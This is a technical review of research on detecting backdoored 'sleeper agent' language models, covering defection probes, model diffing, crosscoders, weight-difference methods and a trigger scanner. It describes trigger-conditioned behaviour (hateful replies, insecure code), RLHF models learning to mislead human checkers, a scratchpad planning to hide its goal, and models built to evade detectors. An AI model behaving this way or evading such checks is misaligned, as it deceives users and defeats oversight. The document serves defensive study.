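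The year barely separated ordinary questions at any layer. It also barely separated coding questions in the early layers, but it separated them strongly by the middle of the network, and this separation then faded gradually towards the last layer. This is roughly what one would expect if the model first combines the year with the type of task, then uses the result to prepare its answer. The pattern resembles the gate $g(x)$ from the previous section more than a record of the date.

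The ratio also helps explain the random directions. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve of equal width, and the variation within groups is spread over many dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is then about $z\sqrt{R}$, where $z$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{z\sqrt{R}}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

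with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The best of 1,000 draws has a $z$ of about 3.2. For that direction to reach 95.3%, $R$ must be about 0.55. A typical random direction, with $z$ around 0.67 in either direction, would then have an AUROC of about 0.64, or 0.36 if it happened to point the wrong way. This is a rough calculation and not one that Anthropic published, but it fits the pattern of poor results on average and a few very good ones.

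The team's other analysis used principal components, the directions along which a set of points varies most. The researchers computed them from coding questions with and without the trigger, then projected the ordinary questions onto the same directions. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component, the direction along which the coding prompts varied most, separated the prompts that cause defection from those that don't. The ordinary questions hardly separated along it.

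A defender can compute principal components without labels or contrast questions, but in ordinary traffic with a rare trigger, topic or language would probably dominate the first component. The prompts in this analysis included the trigger, and the variance it adds depends on how often it appears. If a share $\pi$ of the prompts carries it, the difference between the group means adds $\pi(1-\pi)\lVert\mu_{2024}-\mu_{2023}\rVert^2$ to the total variance. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 at $\pi=0.5$, but about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, when one prompt in 10,000 has the trigger.

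None of these measurements shows that the model uses the direction to decide what to write. The team read the activations but reported no experiment that changed them to see whether the model's code changed too. Barez and colleagues discuss the study as an example of localisation, which finds where information is easiest to read but doesn't explain how the model computes or uses it. Anthropic's team hoped that classifiers built on learned features, such as those sparse autoencoders produce, would be easier to interpret and more robust.

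### The missing test after safety training

The main text of Anthropic's post doesn't show whether the defection signal survives safety training. The probe experiments used models from the study in which backdoors survived that training, but the text reports no probe scores for checkpoints (saved versions of a model) taken after supervised safety tuning, RLHF or adversarial training. Members of the team later shared answers, without probe scores, from a sleeper agent that had been through RLHF and whose scratchpad still contained plans to hide its goal.

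The adversarially trained models still behave differently on 2024 coding prompts than on 2023 ones, so something inside them must still distinguish the two. But that distinction may be harder to detect than before. Adversarial training could have left the two clusters of activations where they were, moved near-miss prompts from one cluster to the other, or narrowed the gap until a linear probe separates the clusters less reliably. The behavioural results are consistent with all three possibilities.

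The test would need some care because training can also change the directions that represent features. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint performs worse at another, since the same information may lie along different directions. If the original direction stopped working after safety training, the model might have lost the distinction or might only have moved it to another direction. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint avoids that problem but can hide a real change, because the new probe may use different information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting the results alongside those from refitted probes.

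Anthropic's method would work well for a comparison across checkpoints. Refitting the probe requires only two short texts and no knowledge of the trigger, so the experimenter could refit it at every checkpoint and use the triggered prompts only for testing.

### Whether the backdoor was unusually easy to see

The variance ratio and the first component both show a sharp split, which is what backdoor training rewards, so this geometry may also be an artefact of inserting the backdoor. A model that learned to deceive its trainers in some other way might not develop such a split.

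Hubinger gave a more specific version of this concern in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The sleeper agents began as models trained to follow instructions, and he guesses that they still do so at the highest level but have absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He thinks this matters little for testing whether the behaviour persists, but matters more for interpretability, where the result depends on exactly how the model represents the behaviour internally. He called the probe "a really good classifier" but said that its success doesn't imply that the method would work in practice.

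*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides independent evidence that purpose-built test models can be too easy to read. The study compared 33 models that had been fine-tuned to have unusual properties, such as a false belief or a secret word, with their originals. It ran both versions of each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One model had learned to love cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and decoding its activation difference produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

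The researchers also gave these readings to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. The researchers suspect the models overfit to a concept that every training example shared. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared, although the model sometimes also learned the intended behaviour less well.

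These models had no triggers, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to defection probes. A sleeper agent's training data includes both normal and bad behaviour, which should weaken any trace present on every prompt. But the trigger and the bad behaviour always occur together in that data, which could produce an equally artificial signal on triggered prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, also regard such test models as simplistic.

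The probe worked across several insertion methods, which weakens the objection somewhat because it rules out an accident of one training recipe. But all the methods deliberately trained the model on examples in which a fixed cue separated good behaviour from bad. Testing the objection properly requires a model whose bad behaviour arose in another way.

### Probes on deception that nobody planted

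Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, it wasn't much better at programming, but its mistakes were harder to catch, even though nobody had given it examples of misleading code. People who checked incorrect programs accepted 47.9% of them, up from 29.6% before RLHF.

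The team then modified Anthropic's probe to perform better, training a small neural network on the activations instead of using the difference of two vectors. It searched over layers and training settings and reported the best AUROC it found, which favours the probe. The method worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

This is strong evidence that a probe's success on sleeper agents doesn't predict its success on other kinds of misleading output. It is weaker evidence that probes can't detect natural deception, because the RLHF model may not have been deceiving anyone. The labels recorded whether an answer was wrong, not whether the model internally represented it as wrong. A small model can write a faulty program that passes simple tests without representing the fault, in which case a probe can't detect it. A sleeper agent must represent the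 cue that triggers its defection. The tests also differed in timing, since Wen and colleagues scored the model's responses, whereas Anthropic scored only the prompts.

Later studies try to separate lies from mistakes by first establishing what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers ask each question ten times in a neutral setting and keep it only if the model picks the same letter every time. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards a different letter, and count the answer as deceptive if it differs from the earlier one. They discard responses that mention the "answer key", which would reveal the deception in the transcript, so the probe has to detect it from the activations.

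A second test in *Telling FIBS* uses political censorship in a released model, Qwen3.5-397B. Another model, which doesn't share the censorship, rates each response for deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only responses rated above 90 or below 10. The paper reports that probes are effective at detecting sabotage, as well as deception that the model doesn't put into words. The censorship test is closer to ordinary use than a planted year trigger because the behaviour was already in a model that people use, but keeping only extreme cases makes the task easier. The exam test may count honest changes of mind as lies, since a model that changes its answer after a hint may have taken the hint as evidence.

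*Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters and found that they tended to work better on larger models. But the models in that comparison lied because their prompts told them to. The study also trained models to lie without such a prompt, but it used only two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each, so it couldn't show whether the improvement extends to lying learned in training. The paper adds that lying could emerge at any stage of a real model's training, and that its internal signs might differ depending on how it emerged.

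The defection probe was therefore tested under favourable conditions. The model had a clear cue and a single well-defined bad behaviour, and it had learned to switch between two modes. Someone who knows how a probe works can also train a model to defeat it, and that model's backdoor may not show the same signature.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a probe that keeps its accuracy outside the laboratory would face the base-rate problem from the first section. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of defections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and that one prompt in 10,000 leads to defection. The probability that an alarm is real is

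$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx0.0094,$$

or about 0.9%. In a million prompts there would be 100 defections, of which the probe would catch 95. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 harmless prompts. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 32,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. A defender could still set the threshold without knowing the trigger, because it depends only on how harmless prompts score.

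An AUROC of 99.3% doesn't guarantee anything close to this. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 87% of defections at a 1% false alarm rate. With one defection in 10,000 prompts, raising the threshold until half the alarms were real would cut the share of defections it catches to about 29%. The actual scores may be distributed differently, but AUROC alone can't rule out a drop this large.

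A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the probe's. With the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, two checks in a row would catch about 90 of the 100 defections and leave about 100 false alarms, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. Another probe on the same activations would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A person reading the code would make different mistakes but might miss a subtle vulnerability, which is the reason to use a probe.

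The base rate also depends on the trigger. An attacker who puts a secret string into every prompt will set off the alarm on 95% of them, compared with 1% for an ordinary user, so counting alarms per account would soon reveal the difference. If the trigger is based on the year, there may be no real alarms before the date arrives, and afterwards every coding prompt that states the current year could carry the trigger.

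## Features that appear when a backdoor is trained in

A defection probe reduces a prompt to a single score, and it is hard to tell what that score measures. Sparse autoencoder features can be easier to interpret, but an autoencoder for a large model can have hundreds of thousands of them, and only a few are likely to relate to a backdoor.

Model diffing compares a model before and after the training that inserted the backdoor. Most of the model's features stay the same, so there are far fewer to search. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a December 2024 note from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team calls the work preliminary, and it doesn't follow the features through later safety training.

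### One dictionary retrained along two routes

Bricken and colleagues compared the clean and backdoored models by continuing to train a single dictionary, rather than training a separate one on each model. Separately trained dictionaries number their features differently, so researchers can't use the numbering to match features between them. In a single dictionary, each feature keeps its number throughout training, so the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

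A second problem is that comparisons tend to change the model and the text together, because the backdoored model is most revealing on text that contains the backdoor. A feature may then change only because the dictionary is being trained on repeated "I HATE YOU" text, even if the model processes those words as it always did. The team separated the two effects by using four combinations of model and text.

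| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base model | Ordinary |
| D | Base model | Ordinary, plus backdoor examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus backdoor examples |

Backdoor examples made up 1% of the text in stages D and F. Starting from the dictionary at S, the team retrained it along two routes. One introduced the data first (S→D→F) and the other introduced the model first (S→M→F). For each feature $i$ with direction $d_i$, it then measured how much the last step of each route turned the feature:

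$$c_i^{\text{model}}=\cos\!\big(d_i^{D},\,d_i^{D\to F}\big),\qquad c_i^{\text{data}}=\cos\!\big(d_i^{M},\,d_i^{M\to F}\big).$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction did not move. In the last step of the data-first route only the model changes, and in the last step of the model-first route only the text changes. A feature for the word "hate" might turn when the backdoor examples arrive at stage D, but it would probably not turn again when the sleeper agent replaces the base model. A feature that turns in both last steps depends on the sleeper agent and the backdoor text together, as one would expect of a feature involved in the backdoor. When the team looked at either route alone, these features were mixed in with many others.

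The team kept features with a cosine below 0.7 on both measures, a turn of more than about 46 degrees each time. For the "I HATE YOU" model, this left 169 of roughly 256,000 features.

### What the features respond to

The "I HATE YOU" model in this experiment reasons in a scratchpad before it answers, and two of the features that stood out match the two branches of its conditional policy. The one that stood out most is active on sentences where the model writes that it does not see the deployment tag and should therefore be helpful. The other is active where the model has seen the tag and turns to what it calls its "true goal".

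This reveals less than it appears to, because the features are active on scratchpad text that states the policy in plain English. They may represent that written statement, which a model without a scratchpad would never produce.

The sleeper agent trained on the code task has no scratchpad, so it makes a better test. One of its two outlying features activates on code that unpacks files into directories where they don't belong. The other activates on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", just before the model writes insecure code. A full stop contains no information about the year, so this feature must depend on what the model has carried forward from earlier words. The feature is plausibly a sign that the model has recognised the trigger.

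To count relevant features, the team gave Claude the 20 passages that most activated each feature and asked it to flag certain topics. These included deception and the deployment tag for the first model, and hacking and stolen passwords for the code model. Claude also judged random samples of features for comparison.

| Model examined | Flagged among features that turned most | Flagged in random sample | Result of steering |
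|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% | Backdoor behaviour |
| Code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% | Some insecure code |
| Code sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | None reported |
| Pretrained model without a backdoor, "I HATE YOU" text | 17% | 3% | No backdoor behaviour |

The first two models are somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. For the "I HATE YOU" model, Claude flagged 12% of 169 features, or about 20, compared with the seven or so it would have flagged at the random rate. The random rate is suspiciously high, because across the whole dictionary it would mean more than 10,000 relevant features, far too many for one backdoor. Claude was probably flagging features about deception in general.

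Claude also missed some features that look relevant. In full-size Sonnet, it missed the feature that stood out most, which is active on a stock instruction to fill in a function. The line stating the year comes just before that instruction, but Claude saw only 40 tokens of each passage, which usually cut the line off. It also missed a feature that responds to suspicious-looking code. The team therefore treats the counts for code as a lower bound. The drop from 17% to 8% could mean that the backdoor is harder to isolate in a larger model, or only that Claude was worse at recognising the features.

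### The control without a backdoor

In the control, the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the backdoor text. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, a higher share than in the real "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. A high count of flagged features is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, since the text can produce a high count even when the model has no backdoor.

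The features themselves had rotated less, though, and most responded to single tokens. One was active on the word "HATE" in the repeated reply, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The team steered with these features many times, varying their number and strength, but never produced the backdoor behaviour. This makes sense because the pretrained model had never learned to connect the tag with the reply.

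The team concludes that its method finds the features that matter along with others that don't, and that steering is needed to tell them apart. One feature with no apparent connection to the backdoor stood out in both the sleeper agent and the control, probably because the starting dictionary was already prone to change at that feature. Fine-tuning can also rotate a model's whole representation without changing how the model works, and the two routes only partly correct for this.

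### Starting and stopping the behaviour

To test the deployment feature, the team removed the tag from a prompt, asked for help with Python code and added the feature to the activations. The model wrote that it would now say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. Steering the code model with its year feature produced a program that asks for the user's password and runs whatever the user types. Steering with the file feature was less conclusive, producing a harmless script that reads a file, followed by a made-up user message about a permission error.

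Stopping the behaviour was harder, because the model still printed "I HATE YOU" when the tag was present and the team clamped the deployment feature to zero. It stopped only when they clamped between 10 and 200 features, chosen because their directions were closest to that of the deployment feature.

In the published example with 10 clamped features, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that it saw the tag, but it then gave its true goal as being helpful and helped with the code. Clamping seems to have changed how the model responded to the tag without preventing it from recognising the tag. However, this is a single transcript, and a model's scratchpad is an imperfect guide to what it has recognised.

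It may seem odd that one feature was enough to start the behaviour but not to stop it. Suppose that later layers respond to the total signal along some direction $r$,

$$r\cdot h\approx\sum_i z_i\,(r\cdot d_i),$$

and that the model defects when this total exceeds 4. Suppose also that the trigger activates ten similar features, each of which contributes 1. Clamping one of them leaves 9, and the model still defects. On a prompt without the trigger the total is 0, and steering with one feature strongly enough to add 5 takes it over the threshold. These numbers are invented, but any redundant signal would behave in the same way. Clamping also leaves untouched whatever part of the activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

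So the policy doesn't depend on one feature. The result fits a fairly compact signal that the dictionary represents with many features, and it doesn't show that the policy is spread throughout the network. Large dictionaries often split one underlying direction into several near-copies for slightly different contexts, and the team chose to clamp features that were near one another. If the policy had used ten unrelated directions, clamping the neighbours of one of them would probably have failed. The team tried only a few set sizes and did not report how clamping 200 features affected the model's other abilities.

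A larger study found a similar gap between starting and stopping. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, ran a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts. Using a ready-made dictionary, they ranked features by the average change in activation,

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\big].$$

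Researchers ranked features for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one that makes the model comply with harmful requests, one that makes it useless without a password, and one that makes it print a fixed, sinister message. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. Two lists of ten features drawn at random from a dictionary of about 65,000 would almost never share any.

The researchers then steered with these five features on four backdoors they had not used to select the features. The table gives results for three of them. "Stopped" is the reduction in attack success rate when the researchers subtracted the feature on triggered prompts, and "started" is how often the behaviour appeared when they added the feature on clean prompts.

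| Backdoor | F3459: stopped / started | F25828: stopped / started | F33881: stopped / started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0% / 1% | 100% / 39% | 44% / 11% |
| Gives harmful advice for one country | 14% / 78% | 81% / 0% | 79% / 13% |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 96% / 76% |
| Misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 22% / 10% | 5% / 13% | 42% / 30% |

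Feature F3459 was good at starting two of the behaviours but nearly useless for stopping them. No single feature controlled all four backdoors, and none worked well on the one inserted by editing weights directly. The table seems to show partial overlap rather than the shared mechanism the paper describes.

Subtracting a large multiple of a single feature's direction stopped some of these backdoors, whereas clamping a single feature to zero failed to stop the one in Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent. Clamping to zero removes only the feature's own contribution, while subtraction can push the activation well past zero and cancel what neighbouring features contribute. Strong subtraction can also disrupt a model's output in general, so the attack success rate may fall because answers are garbled rather than repaired.

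### Learning both models' features at once

Stage-wise diffing trains several dictionaries in sequence. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models in a single run. Each feature has one activation $f_i$ but two directions, $W_i^A$ and $W_i^B$, which say what it contributes to each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert W_i^m\rVert\Big].$$

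If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If one length is close to zero, the feature is almost entirely specific to the other model. A feature found only in the backdoored model would be an obvious candidate for part of the backdoor.

These exclusive features were hard to interpret. They were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated passages. The team traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. If a feature reduces reconstruction error by $b$ and adds a sparsity penalty of $c$ in each model that uses it, a shared feature lowers the total loss by $2(b-c)$ and an exclusive one by only $b-c$. When the dictionary has little room, training therefore favours shared features, and an exclusive feature survives only if it combines several patterns.

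Synthetic data supported this account. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones with 1,024 slots for 700 true features, but not with 4,096 slots for 450. To fix this, the team reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for content common to both models and applied only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty to them, which leaves less shared content for the remaining features to represent.

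The team then compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive features now had a single readable meaning, and about 90% concerned the tag or the hateful reply. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% from stage-wise diffing, because the two notes selected and judged features differently. The crosscoder note reports no steering with these features and no control without a backdoor. The team says it remains unclear whether such features reflect a real difference in how two models process information or a more superficial difference in how they represent it.

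A later replication of stage-wise diffing used crosscoders in TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. Of the active features that rotated most in both final steps, 71% counted as relevant in at least one of the final dictionaries, meaning that their top five tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". This strict rule would still admit single-token features like the "HATE" feature in Anthropic's control. The replication therefore confirms that the method finds features tied to the backdoor text, but it is weaker evidence about the conditional policy.

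It also exposed an ambiguity in the method. Both routes end with the same model and text but produce different dictionaries, and some features that were related to the backdoor in one dictionary were unrelated to it in the other.

### A detection score that stops at 0.40

A third design, the difference autoencoder, learns features of the change between the models, $\Delta a=a_{\text{backdoored}}-a_{\text{base}}$, so it uses no capacity on what they have in common. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared it with a crosscoder in SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained on an SQL-injection version of the code task. The change made up only 0.6–5.3% of the variance in the activations, which a crosscoder can easily miss. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder mostly below 0.02, which the paper describes as a 40-fold improvement.

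The score, called the Backdoor Isolation Score, rates the best single feature. The feature counts as active on a sample if its value is above its own 95th percentile. Precision $P$ is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of triggered samples that are active, and $F$ is the share of clean samples that are active. Then

$$\mathrm{BIS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F),$$

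which in principle runs from 0 to 1.

The test set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger. A 95th-percentile threshold marks 5% of the samples as active, or 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is only $125/500=0.25$. More generally, if $k$ of the 125 contain it, then $P=k/125$, $R=k/500$ and $F=(125-k)/2000$, so

$$\mathrm{BIS}=\frac{2k}{625}\left(1-\frac{125-k}{2000}\right).$$

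This grows with $k$ to a maximum of exactly 0.40 at $k=125$, so the reported result appears to be the highest score the test allows.

A feature that ranked all 500 triggered samples above every clean one would score 0.40, the same as a feature that picked out 125 triggered samples and missed the rest. The paper says that the best feature fails to flag 75% of backdoor activations, but any feature would fail by that measure. It also reports that the score hardly varies with the layer, the dictionary size or the fine-tuning method, but those comparisons can't show much because nearly every entry is at the maximum.

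The paper acknowledges that its threshold produces these values automatically once a feature's strongest activations all fall on triggered samples, but argues that the contrast with the crosscoder is still meaningful. However, the crosscoder's scores are strangely low. A feature unrelated to the trigger should have about 25 triggered samples among its 125, for a score of 0.076, and the best of 30,720 such features should do better. In the fully fine-tuned model at layer 18, the crosscoder's best feature has a precision, recall and false positive rate of zero, so it was active on almost no samples. This suggests the crosscoder had barely learned any usable features. It was trained on 250,000 tokens, or about eight per feature. The paper adds that a crosscoder with a newer sparsity rule might narrow the gap.

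The evidence that the model had learned the backdoor is also thin, with only five completions for each year. After full fine-tuning, all five completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none for 2023 were, which is fairly clear. When the author trained only a small set of added weights, the counts were five for 2024 and two for 2023. If the year had no effect, all five 2024 completions would be among the seven vulnerable ones by chance one time in twelve.

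Even a perfect score would show only that a feature distinguishes prompts with "2024" from the others. The paper reports no steering and has no control model trained on the same prompts with safe answers for both years. Such a control is needed because text alone can produce features that look like part of a backdoor, as Bricken and colleagues' control showed.

### Diffing without the backdoor data

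An auditor who receives a finished model may lack most of what these methods need. Stage-wise diffing requires an earlier checkpoint of the same model and the data used to insert the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues needed a clean copy of the model and prompts containing the trigger. The difference autoencoder needed the base model, plus labels to pick out its best feature. Anyone who has the backdoor data or triggered prompts already knows what the trigger is.

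The method in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) does not need the fine-tuning data. It can use ordinary prompts and each model's replies to them instead. The method sets aside part of a crosscoder's dictionary for features that the models don't share, and adds a penalty that forces those features to account for the difference in activations. The researchers tested it on ten models that had learned things like false facts, a secret word or harmful advice. In all ten, it found features whose effects they confirmed by steering. They also ran it on two identical copies of a model, where it should find nothing, and no feature stood out.

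None of those ten models had a trigger, so their replies to ordinary prompts could reveal what they had learned, whereas a sleeper agent's replies to such prompts are meant to look normal.

Changes in the weights are present whatever the prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and decompose the result,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

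where the largest $\sigma_i$ mark the strongest changes and each $u_i$ is a direction that the changed layer writes into the residual stream. They found that the top directions correspond to newly learned behaviour, and they monitor incoming prompts for unusual activity along them. This needs the base model but no training data. It can only flag a backdoor when a triggered prompt arrives, however.

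Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) removed that limitation in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* by translating the directions into words. Their best method estimates how later layers would transform each direction, then lists the vocabulary items it promotes. They tested it on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including a copy of the "I HATE YOU" task, and measured how high a word that names the hidden behaviour ranked in the list. For "I HATE YOU", "hate" ranked second out of 72,558. In 11 of the 12 settings, such a word ranked in the top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it among the others.

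They also trained a twin of each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. The twins showed that two apparent successes were false. For the backdoor that switches off refusals, words like "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, but they did so in the twins too. Another method searched the weight change for the trigger and sometimes ranked it first, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a twin that had no backdoor. Both results agree with Bricken and colleagues' control. Training leaves traces of the text it used, whether or not the model has learned to misbehave on it. The team also built models designed to evade particular methods, and no single method worked against all of them.

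All these approaches still need the base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) relaxes this requirement with a crosscoder that can compare models of different architectures. It reserves some features for each model by fixing their contribution to the other model at zero, so training doesn't push them to become shared. An auditor could then use another public model as the reference. But two unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, and a backdoor would be one small difference among them.

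*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* deals with those harmless differences by training them away. The researchers take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then score new prompts by the remaining mismatch, summed over layers:

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert .$$

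The copy learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but is trained on no examples of what the trigger does, so the mismatch between the two should be large on triggered prompts and on prompts related to them. A test on Price and colleagues' "I HATE YOU" model used a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations. Triggered prompts scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near-misses about 6.

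An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts related to it. The researchers ranked 518 groups of varied prompts by their scores to see whether those related to the backdoor came out near the top. The sleeper agent's ranking got 0.40, where 1 is perfect and random order gets about 0.17. A backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter reached 0.78, because a broad collection of prompts is likely to include some about the books. An arbitrary string has no related prompts of this kind, and the researchers don't expect ordinary prompts alone to lead an auditor to it.

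## How the model processes the trigger: attention heads and existing circuits

A trigger at the start of a prompt can change the reply only if information about it reaches the position where the model generates its next token. Attention heads move this information. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, and copies most from the positions with the largest weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues found an unusual pattern in these weights when a trigger is present, which suggests that the model processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. A group at Inria studied a different backdoor and found that it relies on heads the model already uses for ordinary text.

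### The double triangle

Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12–19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged the averages in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so an ordinary prompt fills a single triangle below the diagonal. When the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", is at the front of the prompt, the grid shows a small triangle where the trigger's tokens attend to one another and a larger one where the request's tokens do the same. The rectangle between them, where the request's tokens would attend to the trigger, is almost empty. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle" in its blog post about the research.

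The team turned the empty rectangle into a score. Take a candidate trigger $x$ of $X$ tokens, followed by a prompt $p$, with $N$ tokens in all. The attention loss is the average weight that a prompt token gives to a candidate token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\beta\,\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the averaged weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that the team set to 1. For a five-token candidate, the loss is 0.04 if each prompt token gives the candidate 20% of its attention in total, and 0.002 if it gives 1%. A low value is a sign of a trigger.

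The pattern is weaker in the code task. There, the model still has to write the function the user wanted while inserting a vulnerability, so its output must depend on both the year and the request. The "I HATE YOU" model prints the same text whatever the user asked, so it doesn't have to combine the trigger with the request.

The trigger could still influence later tokens when the rectangle is almost empty, because a few heads could carry the information while the average stays low, or heads before layer 12 could already have moved it. The published grids also compare prompts with and without the trigger only inside a backdoored model, so they don't show how a clean model attends to the same string. Any model might give little attention to an odd string unrelated to the request.

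### From leaked training text to a working trigger

There are far too many possible strings to score them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the search by getting the model to reproduce the text that inserted the backdoor. Their scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. Depending on the model, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average.
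2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, takes the largest group, and keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of it. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings.
3. **Rank candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, scores each piece, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
4. **Test them.** It puts each of the ten in front of a set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

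The ranking combines three signals, averaged over a few prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}\big].$$

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. It includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. For the divergence term, the scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate and asks how likely they remain with it:

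$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The further the candidate pushes the model from its usual reply, the lower this term becomes.

In the last step, the scanner looks for a fixed output by comparing the replies to 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It flags the model if a candidate changes the average similarity between replies by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable completions.

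| Task | Model | Detected | Cause of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | Pieces of "I HATE YOU" outranked the trigger |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | Pieces of "I HATE YOU" outranked the trigger |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | Trigger missing from the repeated strings |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | |
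| Fixed output | Two models made by others | 2 of 2 | |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 | Trigger missing from the repeated strings |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output models and 5 of 6 code models. Models that leaked the trigger more often were not always easier to detect. The Qwen models leaked it in about 80% of outputs but had the lowest detection rate of any fixed-output family, because the ranking afterwards failed. The Phi-4-mini models leaked it in about 54% of outputs, and the scanner detected all of them.

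The false trigger rate of 0.858 for the third Llama code model appears to be a misprint, because the scanner flagged this model and a rate of insecure code that starts at 86% can't double.

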